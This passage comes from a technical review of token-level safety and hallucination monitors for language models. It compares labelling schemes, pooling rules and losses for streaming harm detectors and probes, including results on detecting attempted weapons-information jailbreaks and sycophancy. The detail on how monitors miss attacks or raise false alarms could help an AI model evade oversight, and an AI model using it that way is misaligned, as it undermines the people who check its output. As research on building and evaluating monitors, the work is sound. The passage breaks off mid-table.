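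In the method they adopted, a language model splits each response into sentences and labels each one harmful or harmless. A part-of-speech tagger then finds content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, in the harmful sentences, and these get the label 1. Words such as "of" and "and" get a 0, as does everything in a harmless sentence.

The researchers' deletion instructions include an example sentence that lists insurance fraud and property theft as means of financial gain. The sample answer deletes only "fraud" and "theft". If the sentence counted as harmful, the content-word rule would also mark "financial", "gain", "insurance" and "property". In this example, the deletion method, which the researchers rejected, picks out the harmful words more precisely.

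FineHarm's labels are closer to sentence labels than to token labels, because once a sentence is labelled harmful, a grammatical rule alone determines which of its tokens are positive. Nobody judges whether "insurance" is more or less harmful than "fraud". In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words are positive. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, the rule marks roughly 71% of the words in them.

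The researchers trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter detector on labels from each of the three methods. The content-word labels gave the best macro F1, at 97.9, compared with 92.8 for deletion and 89.9 for the probability gap. (F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful and for benign responses.) But these figures measure only how well the detector classified whole responses. Marking most of a harmful sentence gives a detector many positive tokens to learn from, which may help it classify responses even if many of the marked words are harmless.

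Li and colleagues used the sentence labels to filter responses, keeping a harmful response only if it contained at least one harmful sentence and a benign response only if all its sentences were benign. This kept about 91% of the harmful responses but only 55% of the benign ones. The labelling model apparently flagged at least one sentence in nearly half of the supposedly benign responses, perhaps because its instructions were to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences. The filter removed these doubtful flags from the benign responses, but it probably also removed the hardest benign examples. It did not remove such flags from the harmful responses, so some of the 46% are probably sensitive rather than harmful. Ant Group's team inspected FineHarm by hand for the *SingProbe Technical Report* and found substantial noise in its fine-grained labels.

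### Training on tokens and responses together

The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), which Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, is a separate detector. It is a version of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, that reads the prompt and response as text, and training changes all of its weights. One output scores each token, and another scores the whole response from its last token. The loss has three parts:

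L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_response + β · L_logic

The first two are ordinary cross-entropy losses on the token labels and the response label. The third ties the two outputs together:

L_logic = −log(1 − r + r · m)

Here r is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score. If r is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the loss is −log 0.28 = 1.27, because the detector gives the response a high score but gives every token a low one. Raising one token's score to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05. If r is close to 0, the loss is close to 0 whatever the token scores are.

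The researchers compared SCM with detectors of the same size trained only on complete responses. They ran those detectors on complete responses and on partial ones, as a streaming monitor would. The table gives macro F1.

| Size | SCM, streaming | Ordinary detector, whole response | Ordinary detector, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.6 | 95.7 | 88.8 |
| 1.5B | 97.9 | 98.2 | 87.8 |
| 7B | 97.5 | 92.8 | 78.6 |

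SCM ends a response after flagging four tokens, which happened on average 18% of the way through a harmful response. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10%. The ordinary detectors mostly fail in streaming because of false alarms. At 7 billion parameters, the ordinary detector wrongly flagged about 37% of benign responses, while SCM wrongly flagged about 2%. This is strong evidence that a streaming detector needs training on unfinished text. But the test set went through the same filter as the training data, so it also lacks many of the benign responses most likely to cause false alarms.

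The evidence that the token labels caused the improvement is weaker. When Li and colleagues set α to 0, which removes the token labels from the loss, SCM produced frequent false alarms. They conclude that response-level information isn't enough on its own. But with α at 0, only L_logic still acts on the token scores, and it can push the highest score up but never down. False alarms are expected with that loss, so the test provides little evidence about losses designed to learn token scores from response labels.

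### A detector without token labels

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that token labels are unnecessary because a model trained to judge finished text already represents risk token by token. The method reads the activations of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, as the classifier processes the conversation. This is similar to a probe, except that the activations come from a separate guard model rather than the model that writes the response.

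Fang and colleagues convert each activation into sparse autoencoder features and, for every labelled example, take each feature's highest value over all the tokens. They then score feature j by how well it separates unsafe examples from safe ones:

s_j = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) / (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe)

For instance, a feature that averages 3.0 on unsafe examples and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, scores 2.5/2 = 1.25. The method keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. The risk at each new token is the sum of these features' current values, each multiplied by its score s_j, and generation stops if the sum exceeds a threshold.

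Fang and colleagues' method doesn't require token labels. They call it training-free, which is a slight overstatement because they trained the autoencoder themselves for the main experiments and need a safe or unsafe label for each example to choose the features.

NExT-Guard's F1 for unsafe text averages 90.8 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on three sets of responses. The best rival streaming detectors reach 84.4 and 77.0. The whole lead on responses comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scores 88.8 and no other system in the comparison exceeds 63.7. On the other two response sets, NExT-Guard averages 82.1, while Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream, a detector trained on token labels, averages 83.7.

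NExT-Guard's lead on prompts depends on whether borderline cases count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard can label text "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 4B streaming version averages 90.7 on the same three prompt sets if controversial counts as unsafe, almost level with NExT-Guard. Fang and colleagues' lower figures for it closely match its scores when controversial counts as safe. So the results show that a detector can do about as well without token labels, but not that it does better.

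The comparison also does not cleanly separate detectors trained with token labels from those trained without them. Fang and colleagues list Kelp among the systems trained on token labels, but Li, Wu and colleagues trained it with response labels only (*Kelp*, 2025). Kelp is a probe, a network of 20 million parameters attached to the frozen model it monitors.

In a variant of their method, Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial token labels, marking a token as unsafe if it activated one of the three best features and the whole response was unsafe. This variant did slightly worse, with averages of 90.4 and 82.0. Labels derived from the features add little information to them, so this result isn't strong evidence against token labels.

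### Firing before the harmful text

Fang and colleagues also criticise detectors trained on token labels for stopping responses too early. They selected 300 responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate, had human annotators mark the explicitly risky tokens, and compared the first marked token with the point where each detector would have stopped the response. NExT-Guard's stopping points had roughly the same distribution as the human marks. SCM-7B and Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, both trained on token labels, stopped far more responses near the beginning, before the unsafe text. The researchers attribute these early stops to overfitting on individual keywords.

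The comparison is between two distributions, so a detector could match the overall pattern while stopping individual responses too early or too late. A lower threshold also usually makes a detector fire sooner. Selecting responses with an obvious unsafe part excludes those where harm builds up gradually and even people would disagree about where it starts.

SCM's early firing could be intentional, since Li and colleagues designed its training to make each token's score partly reflect how the response might continue. They count SCM's attention to "However" in the poaching example as a success, even though FineHarm's rule would label that word 0. If a monitor only has to stop harmful responses, firing early is a fault only when it adds false alarms. It is always a fault if the monitor has to show a reviewer which text is harmful, because the highlighted words are harmless.

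This defence works less well for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is also a separate detector. Its developers had several language models continue each unsafe response from every token, and treated a token as suspicious if at least 85% of the completed responses were unsafe or controversial. This test alone would have labelled tokens by what was likely to follow. Because models may write something harmful after a harmless beginning, the developers added a second judge and told it to assess only the text so far. The first token that failed both tests, and every token after it, received the response's label. A detector that fires before harmful text appears is therefore departing from its training labels, unless the judge and the human annotators disagreed about what already counts as unsafe. For example, the judge might label a sentence unsafe because it agrees to help with a crime, even if it contains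 no explicitly risky content.

Early scores can help predict whether the rest of a response will be unsafe. Ant Group's team tested this with SingProbe, a probe on the monitored model, trained with response labels. They took 500 prompts, each with the safe beginning of a response, recorded the probe's score at the last safe token, and had the model continue each response eight times. A separate safety model judged whether the continuations were safe. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores and 43% in the group with the highest, compared with 12% overall.

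The prompt may explain some of this, since a harmful request makes both a high score and a harmful continuation more likely. Although the scores predict harm well, more than half of the continuations were safe even in the top group, so a monitor that stopped every response there would mostly stop safe ones.

Whether early firing adds false alarms depends on the text. Ant Group's team found that the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged at most 0.07% of responses on ordinary material such as maths problems, coding tasks and general instructions. Harmless text on sensitive subjects is harder to judge. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies over-refusal of such text as a main weakness of streaming detectors, because they can't see what follows. *SentGuard* (2026) attributes unstable decisions and frequent false positives to the fragmented meaning of single tokens, and checks each completed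 sentence instead.

Qwen's own results fit this concern. On responses from XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts with alarming words, the 4B and 8B streaming detectors score about four or five F1 points below the versions that classify the finished response, compared with an average gap of two to three points across all English response benchmarks. F1 also falls when a detector misses harmful responses, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

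Ant Group's benchmark, SingStreamBench, includes many responses with a long safe beginning. SingProbe's token-level AUROC on this benchmark is 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.87 to 0.89 for the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream. All of these detectors score about 0.95 on FineHarm, but Ant Group's team doubt that dataset's labels. These results are some evidence that token labels aren't necessary for good localisation, although the systems also differ in their base models and training data.

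### Marking false words in short answers

False statements are easier to label than harmful ones, because a token can naturally be considered at fault if changing it would make the statement true. In a brief experiment in 2025, a researcher used such labels to train a probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer contained two facts, so that even the incorrect ones would be partly true.

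The researcher compared four ways of training a linear probe on the same layer, including using the average activation over the sequence, using only the last token, and copying the answer's label to every token. The first two did similarly well at classifying whole answers, while copying labels did badly, probably because correct and incorrect answers often start with the same words.

The fourth probe learned from labels on individual tokens. The researcher asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to mark the false tokens in about 150 incorrect answers. In around 10% of cases it left tokens out of its reply, and in around 30% it marked nothing as false. The researcher discarded both groups, leaving about 100 labelled answers. The discarded answers may have had the least obvious errors, which would make the remaining task easier than the original.

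On held-out examples, this probe usually highlighted the false words and little else. It missed some, including errors in answers about Warsaw and Sofia, and performed poorly on words of several tokens. The probe trained on averages was much less precise. Within a pair, the same token scored highest in both the correct and the incorrect answer, so this probe could classify answers without locating the error.

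The token-trained probe also classified whole answers better than the average-trained one, although it learned from 114 labelled statements and the other from more than 600. However, the two probes had different test sets, and the researcher used test results to choose the regularisation strength, which limits how large the weights can grow. With so little data, either problem could have affected the comparison.

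The probe mostly failed to generalise when the researcher tried it on a few statements that weren't in question-and-answer form. Claude had also written all the text, so the probe learned how Qwen's activations look when Qwen reads another model's mistakes. Those activations may look different when Qwen makes its own mistakes, and the data couldn't teach the probe to recognise an intention to lie.

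Some false words can't be recognised as false when they appear. "The human heart has two" becomes a true sentence if the next word is "atria" and a false one if it is "chambers". An annotator who reads the whole false sentence would label "two" as the error, but a probe has to score that token before the next word appears.

### Averaging critics to find reasoning errors

Reasoning errors are also hard to label, because one mistake can make later results wrong. Suppose a solution says that 7 × 8 = 54 and that adding 10 gives 64. The "54" is an error, but it isn't obvious whether "64" should count as a second one, since the addition is correct but the result is wrong.

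*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives human annotators conflicting rules for such cases. One rule is to mark both an error and any later error that it causes. Another is to mark the later step only if it contains a new, independent mistake. The instructions to the models that produced the labels list wrong final answers as errors, so those models would probably mark "64".

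Min and colleagues used these labels to train TokenHD, a family of separate detectors based on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to maths problems, and four other models acted as critics. Each critic copied out the parts of a solution that it flagged as wrong. The copied text matched the original exactly only 64% of the time on average, often because of differences in formulas or line breaks. Obeso and colleagues dropped entity spans they couldn't match. Min and colleagues instead had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, repair the copies in up to three rounds, which raised the match rate to 98%.

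A critic may flag a step on one reading and accept it on the next, so each critic reviews every solution several times. A token's soft label from that critic is the share of reviews that flagged it. If the label is 0.5, cross-entropy is lowest when the detector also outputs 0.5, so training doesn't push the detector towards a confident answer on a disputed token.

The four critics differ in quality, but a simple average weights them equally. Min and colleagues therefore learned weights that brought the combined labels closest to those of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small validation set. o4-mini received a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30, QwQ-32B about 0.09, and the smallest critic almost nothing.

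Suppose o4-mini flags a token in three of four reviews, GPT-4.1 flags it in one of four, and the other two critics never flag it. A simple average gives (0.75 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and the weighted average gives 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53. At a threshold of 0.5, only the weighted average marks the token as an error.

The weighted labels from all four critics had a token-level F1 of 78.2 against GPT-5 and o3, compared with 60.2 for the simple average. Weighted labels from only the two best critics scored about the same, at 78.8. So the weights help mainly by reducing the influence of the weak critics, which add almost nothing to label quality.

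Wrong tokens are rare, so the training loss also gives them more weight. If 10% of the tokens in a solution are wrong, each wrong token counts nine times as much as a correct one, so the two groups have equal total weight.

The table gives token-level F1 on solutions that contain errors.

| Detector | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench maths | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
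| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

The smallest TokenHD beats QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than 50 times its size that helped label its training data. On correct MATH-500 solutions, TokenHD-8B leaves 98.7% of tokens unflagged. An F1 in the sixties still means many missed or wrongly flagged tokens, but the labels also limit how high a detector can score. GPT-5 and o3 jointly supplied the MATH-500 test labels, yet GPT-5 alone scores only 86.7 against them and o3 only 82.0, so even very strong models disagree about a considerable share of the tokens.

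People rated a sample of the test labels at 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science and 4.55 for code. These ratings are reassuring, but the raters assessed existing marks with help from another language model, and agreeing with a mark is easier than independently putting one in the same place. The researchers also removed training solutions with a wrong final answer but no error the critics could find, so TokenHD never trained on the mistakes that were hardest to spot.

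TokenHD-8B performs worse on unfamiliar material. When trained only on maths, it scores 49.4 and 41.3 on two coding benchmarks, and adding code to the training data raises these scores to 73.6 and 70.2. It scores 41.4 on MATH-500 when the solutions come from Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4o-mini, and training on more of Gemini's solutions adds only about one point.

Min and colleagues also compared TokenHD with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They gave every token the score of its step. The larger process reward model, with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 34.6 on MATH-500, about 30 points below TokenHD-8B. Some of this gap is inevitable, because copying a step's score to all its tokens will flag many correct ones. But the models also differ in their training data and in what their scores mean, and all used the same threshold of 0.5. A fairer test of label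 granularity would be to train the same Qwen3 model once on step labels and once on token labels.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to correct each of its own wrong solutions. It corrected 16.9% of them when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.1% when the suspicious paragraphs were marked, and 19.9% when the suspicious tokens were marked. The advantage of token marks over paragraph marks was larger on the first attempt, at 11.4% compared with 8.9%. But even marking the error spans from the test labels raised the final rate to only 20.3%, so paragraph marks were nearly as useful as token marks for this purpose.

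## Learning token scores from one label per response

Giving a whole response one yes-or-no label takes much less work than the repeated reviews behind Min and colleagues' token labels, and many datasets contain only response labels. A researcher can train a probe to identify which tokens explain the response label, instead of copying that label to every token. This requires an assumption about how token labels relate to response labels.

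### Responses as bags of tokens

Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier on bags of items when only the bags have labels. Oded Maron and Tomás Lozano-Pérez published a general framework for it in 1997. For a probe, each response is a bag and its tokens are the items. If y_i is the unknown label of token i, the usual assumption is

y = max(y_1, …, y_n)

A positive response therefore has at least one positive token, and a negative response has none.

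Under this assumption, a negative label is far more informative than a positive one. If every fact in Ada Norling's biography were true, the label 0 would mean that all 200 tokens are negative, whereas the label 1 means only that at least one of them is wrong. The probe therefore has to learn largely by elimination. Words such as "joined" and "astronomer" also occur in negative responses, where they must score low, so they can't explain the positive labels.

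An invented date fits the assumption well, because the "62" alone makes the biography positive and a biography without errors contains no such token. But negative examples are scarce, as they are with ChatGPT's biographies. If each answer names 13 entities, and each entity independently has a one in five chance of being false, only about 5% of answers will be free of errors.

The assumption fits less well when harm builds up over a text. A shopping list might contain no item that is harmful on its own, yet the whole list might reveal a plan. The assumption can still hold for the activations, because the activation at a late token draws on the whole list. But a high score at that token would show where the evidence became sufficient, and highlighting that word wouldn't help a reviewer much.

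An omission, such as the museum assistant's silence about the counterfeit vase, breaks the assumption completely, because no token is responsible for the positive label. Training still pushes the probe to score at least one token highly in every positive response, so some token will get a high score anyway, perhaps "smoothly".

### Six pooling rules

To learn from response labels, a probe has to combine its token scores into one response score. Let z_i = w · h_i + b be the logit of token i, its value before the sigmoid. A pooling rule combines the token logits into a response logit z, and the cross-entropy loss compares σ(z) with the response's label. McKenzie and colleagues tested all the rules below except top-K.

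| Pooling | Response logit z | Tokens that drive training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z_1 + … + z_n)/n | All of them, equally |
| Last token | z_n | Only the last |
| Maximum | max z_i | Only the highest |
| Top-K | Mean of the K highest z_i | The K highest, equally |
| Softmax | Σ a_i z_i, where a_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ) | Mostly the highest |
| Attention | Σ a_i z_i, where a_i = exp(m_i) / Σ_j exp(m_j) and m_i = u · h_i + c | Those with the largest learned weights |

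All tokens share the same w and b, so training never changes one token's score alone. The pooling rule determines how much each token's activation contributes to the update. The negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the response logit z is y − σ(z), and for each token's score z_i it is that value multiplied by ∂z/∂z_i. This factor is 1/n for every token under the mean and 1/K for each selected token under top-K. Under the maximum, it is 1 for the highest-scoring token and 0 for the rest.

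At temperature τ = 1, the softmax share is a_i(1 + z_i − z), which is negative for any token whose logit is more than 1 below the response logit. Training on a positive response therefore slightly lowers the scores of those tokens. The softmax rule behaves like the maximum when τ is near 0 and like the mean when τ is very large.

Attention pooling learns a second list of weights, u, that sets how much each token counts, so a token can have a high score but little influence. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave most weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

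### Three texts under the same rules

Three example texts show how much the choice matters. The first is harmless but contains one alarming word. The second is harmful throughout, though no token stands out. The third is a long answer with one false date, which is a single token in this example.

| Text | Token logits | Mean | Maximum | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, one alarming word | nine at −3, one at +4 | −2.30 | 4 | −0.67 |
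| Harmful throughout | five at +1, five at −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long answer, one false date | 99 at −3, one at +4 | −2.93 | 4 | −0.67 |

The maximum detects the false date but ranks the harmless text above the harmful one. The mean ranks those two correctly but gives the false date the lowest score, which would fall further if the answer were longer. Top-3 ranks the harmful text highest. It gives the false date a higher logit than the mean does, but that logit is still below 0 and equal to the harmless text's. Softmax with τ = 1 gives 3.94, 0.76 and 3.42, so it behaves much like the maximum.

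In both the harmless text and the long answer, one token scores high and the rest score low. Whether that token is a false alarm or a correct detection depends on what the probe is for. Distinguishing the two requires better token scores, because pooling can't do it.

The pooling rule also affects how quickly the token scores improve. When the harmless text appears in training with the label 0, the maximum pushes the alarming word's score down with a strength of 0.98, compared with 0.11 for top-3 and 0.009 for the mean. The maximum therefore corrects the false alarm fastest, although it also produces the worst one, provided the training data contains texts of this kind.

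When the long answer is labelled 1, the mean pushes up the scores of all 100 tokens equally, although 99 of them are fine. Top-3 pushes up two ordinary tokens as strongly as the date. The maximum pushes up only the date, but only because the date already has the highest score. Early in training, another token may score higher and be pushed up instead, which is also a risk with Obeso and colleagues' span-max loss.

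### Scoring first or pooling first

All six rules in the table score each token and then pool the scores. A probe can instead pool the activations into one vector and score that vector. For a linear probe, the order makes no difference when pooling by the mean, but it does when pooling by the maximum.

If a probe has weights (1, 1) and an offset of −4, and two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), scoring each token first gives both a logit of −1, so the maximum is −1. Pooling the activations first, by taking the maximum in each dimension, gives (3, 3) and a logit of +2. Pooling first lets the probe combine evidence from different tokens. But no token has the activation (3, 3), so there is no token score to show a reviewer, and two unrelated words can together cause a false alarm.

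In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) converted the activations of a version of GPT-4o into sparse autoencoder features, took each feature's highest value across the text, and trained a linear classifier on these pooled values. This worked better than probing the raw activations. Averaging the raw activations, after scaling each to the same norm, worked substantially worse than using only the last token's activation.

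Kramár and colleagues describe most probes as a transformation of each activation followed by an aggregation into one number. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, the transformation mattered more when the aggregation was a maximum than when it was a mean. The paper's detector takes the maximum of each feature over all the tokens and then scores the resulting vector. The researchers tested it on four question-answering datasets with three language models. Converting each activation into 256 learned features before taking the maximum raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.057, while the same change moved the results for the mean by at most 0.002. On raw activations, the maximum did worse than the mean in 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, but with learned features it did better in all 12.

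This is probably because a single number in a raw activation rarely has a clear meaning by itself. Taking the maximum of each number separately across tokens breaks up combinations that mattered within a token. A learned feature can capture such a combination before the maximum is taken.

### Where the evidence sits in the text

The best pooling rule depends on how the evidence is distributed. Evidence that a situation is high-stakes, for example, is usually spread over the whole conversation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations from an unfamiliar dataset, the best mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.774 and the attention probe 0.755, while the last-token probes reached only 0.69.

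The result was the opposite for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The training replies follow a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the sycophantic and honest versions usually differ only in the final word. The best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.879 on unfamiliar maths questions, and the mean-pooled probes ranked last. Mean pooling averages the one informative word with a dozen that are the same in both versions, which dilutes the signal. Attention pooling stayed competitive on the training topics because it can learn which tokens to weight most. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's error.

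The template puts the evidence at the end, so this result doesn't show that sycophancy in ordinary conversations is easiest to detect there. It is still a fair demonstration of the general point because the model and pipeline were the same for both behaviours.

McKenzie and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Taking the maximum token score worked less well than the mean, softmax and attention on most of their high-stakes datasets, but nearly as well on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may decide the label. The mean did best with small training sets, but softmax and attention overtook it when given more examples.

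### From the exact answer to adaptive selection

Earlier research on false answers tried to find the right token before training the probe. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that information about truthfulness is most salient at what Tillman and Mossing describe as the "exact answer" tokens, the words that carry the core meaning of a response. If someone asks when Ada Norling joined the observatory and the model replies with a full sentence, the exact answer is the year.

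To use this in a detector, you have to find those tokens, and researchers have prompted a language model to do so. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, object that the detector then depends heavily on how capable that model is. The method also suits short questions better than biographies, which contain dozens of facts and no single answer.

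Niu and colleagues' own method, HaMI, uses multiple-instance learning to choose the tokens and train the detector together. A small neural network gives every token a score. In a response of n tokens, HaMI selects the k highest scores, where k is a tenth of n, rounded down, plus one. The main part of the loss compares a hallucinated response with a correct one:

L = 1 − (mean of the top k scores in the hallucinated response) + (mean of the top k scores in the correct response)

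Minimising the loss raises the scores of the highest-scoring tokens in the hallucinated response and lowers the scores of the highest-scoring tokens in the correct one. Including the correct response's tokens is useful because they are the detector's worst false alarms. A further term, (s_i − s_{i−1})², penalises differences between the scores s of neighbouring tokens.

Both parts of this loss make precise localisation harder. For Norling's biography, k would be 21, but the false date has only four tokens, so the loss would raise the scores of at least 17 tokens outside it. The second term would also penalise a sharp rise between "19" and "62". Niu and colleagues note that the selected tokens may be near the exact answer rather than in it. Such imprecision does little harm to a detector that only classifies whole responses.

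HaMI was tested on short answers to questions from four datasets, using three language models. It had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA, an earlier classifier that reads the last token, in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, but the lead ranged from 0.002 to 0.093 and was below 0.025 in ten of them.

A second version of HaMI gained more. It samples several answers to the same question, measures the share that agree in meaning with the answer under test, and multiplies every activation by 1 plus that share. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, this weighting raised HaMI's AUROC from 0.854 to 0.897. Reading only the last token, apparently with the same weighting, gave 0.890, so most of the improvement in this case came from sampling more answers rather than from choosing better tokens. In the four combinations where Niu and colleagues compared token choices, answers averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, so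 the last token was never far from the error.

### A second look at HaMI

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* repeats the comparison with new answers and labels, and adds long answers from LongFact++, which have a median length of about 740 tokens. The table gives the AUROC, which for short answers is averaged over the four datasets.

| Detector | Short, Llama 8B | Short, Mistral 12B | Short, Llama 70B | Long, Llama 8B | Long, Llama 70B |
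|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (last token) | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| HaMI, weighted by agreement | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Mean of learned features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of learned features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.783 | 0.739 |

On short answers, unweighted HaMI is barely better than the last-token classifier for the two smaller models and worse for the largest. On long answers it is clearly better, by 0.064 and 0.028. Selecting tokens should help most on long answers, since a false name in the middle of 740 tokens may have little effect on the last token's activations.

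Weighting by agreement makes no difference on long answers. On short questions, generating and comparing the extra answers made the weighted version 7 to 34 times slower than ordinary generation. The detector that takes feature-wise maximums adds a median of 0.5% to generation time, because it only updates a running maximum as the model writes.

Plain averaging beats HaMI on long answers by 0.048 and 0.074, which is more surprising because the mean should dilute errors if they are rare. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* makes this argument mathematically. If a feature is active on only 5% of the tokens and the highest-scoring token also has the largest activation, the gradient through that feature is at least 20 times larger under the maximum than under the mean. But this calculation uses the same weights for both rules, so it doesn't predict which trained detector will be more accurate. For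 the larger model on long answers, the two trained detectors tied.

The labels may be part of the explanation. The researchers counted a long answer as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported. The median answer has 13 or 14 checked entities, so a single false one is less than 8% of the total and the answer is labelled 0. This violates the multiple-instance learning assumption that one positive instance makes the whole answer positive. A detector that correctly gives the false entity a high score is penalised, because the loss treats every token in a negative answer as correct. Averaging the token scores suits these labels because they depend on the proportion of errors.

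The detectors also differ in architecture and training loss, so the table can't isolate the effect of pooling on HaMI's results. Comparing the mean and the maximum of learned features isolates this effect better, since only the pooling differs.

### Weighting the loss instead of the score

A streaming monitor has to pool before the response is complete. Cunningham and colleagues therefore smooth the token logits and then weight each position in the loss.

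The first step averages each logit with the 15 before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})/16

The second step computes a separate loss for every window, using the exchange's label y, and adds the losses up with softmax weights:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

This method resembles softmax pooling, but it computes many losses and averages them, whereas softmax pooling averages the logits and computes one loss. It handles harmful exchanges that begin with harmless text by giving almost no weight to windows with clearly negative logits. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless even though the exchange has the label 1.

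The table shows the effect for two exchanges of 1,000 windows, with τ = 1 and made-up logits.

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 900 windows at −4, 100 at +3 | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless: 984 windows at −4, 16 at +3 | 0.07 | 2.89 |

With equal token weights, the loss is large when the probe correctly scores the harmless opening of the harmful exchange, and close to zero when it raises a false alarm in the harmless exchange. Softmax weights reverse this, which suits a monitor that stops at the first flag.

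At the start of training the logits are all similar, so the weights are nearly equal and the method works much like copying the label to every token. The weights favour high-scoring tokens only as the probe improves. This may be why the method worked better than the alternatives Cunningham and colleagues tried. One alternative scored each position by the highest probability so far, so only the highest-scoring position received a gradient, which can make training difficult. They also tried changing gradually from ordinary scores to this running maximum, but that did worse than softmax weights too.

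The probe's test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get a Claude model to reveal information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Smoothing and softmax weights each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The final probe missed about 1.4% of attacks with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Windows of about 16 tokens did better than shorter or much longer ones. A flag anywhere in the exchange counted as a detection, so these results don't show whether the probe flagged the harmful part.

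The smoothing works better for detecting harm than for detecting invented facts. If one alarming word scores +4 among tokens at −3, the window average is −2.56, far too low to trigger an alarm. A false date with one wrong token gets the same average, so the probe would miss it. Even if all four tokens of "14 June 1962" scored +4, the average would reach only −1.25.

### Requiring several windows to agree

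Softmax weights still let a few high-scoring windows dominate. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace many false alarms to this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. In one example, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease, and a probe trained with Cunningham and colleagues' loss flags the request.

He and colleagues keep the 16-token windows and the exchange-level labels but change the loss. They average the eight windows with the highest logits and compare the result with the label. For harmless exchanges only, they add a penalty on the variance of the window logits, with more weight on the higher ones:

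penalty = Σ_t p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ_t p_t, where p_t = σ(z̄_t/2)

μ is the average of the window logits under the same weights. A harmless exchange is penalized if its logit peaks suddenly, but not if it stays low and steady. He and colleagues don't apply the penalty to harmful exchanges because their evidence may legitimately occur in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. Penalizing those exchanges too gave worse average results.

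Taking the eight highest windows is meant to ensure that several pieces of text support an alarm. But the windows overlap, and a single token appears in 16 of them. In a long text with one token at +4 and the rest at −3, the eight highest windows all contain that token and average −2.56. The smoothing protects against this spike, and taking eight windows instead of one adds no further protection. Using eight may still help by spreading each update over more tokens, since eight neighbouring windows cover 23.

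The main result is a 35.55% improvement in recall at a 1% false-positive rate over strong streaming baselines. It isn't clear whether this is a proportional gain or a difference in percentage points. If a baseline caught 50% of harmful exchanges, a proportional gain would raise that to 68%, and a gain in percentage points would raise it to 86%. He and colleagues also report a 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC, which is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%, so the recall figure may also be in percentage points.

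Log-space AUROC measures recall at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so half of the range lies below 1%. The two figures above come from biological-weapons tests on Llama-3.1-8B. On those tests, averaging the top eight windows accounted for 13.5 of the 16.8 points, and the variance penalty for the other 3.3.

The gains are smaller on other datasets. The next table shows He and colleagues' results for the same model, averaged separately over seven chemical test sets and over the six high-stakes datasets that McKenzie and colleagues assembled.

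| Training method | Chemical weapons | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7% | 67.1% |
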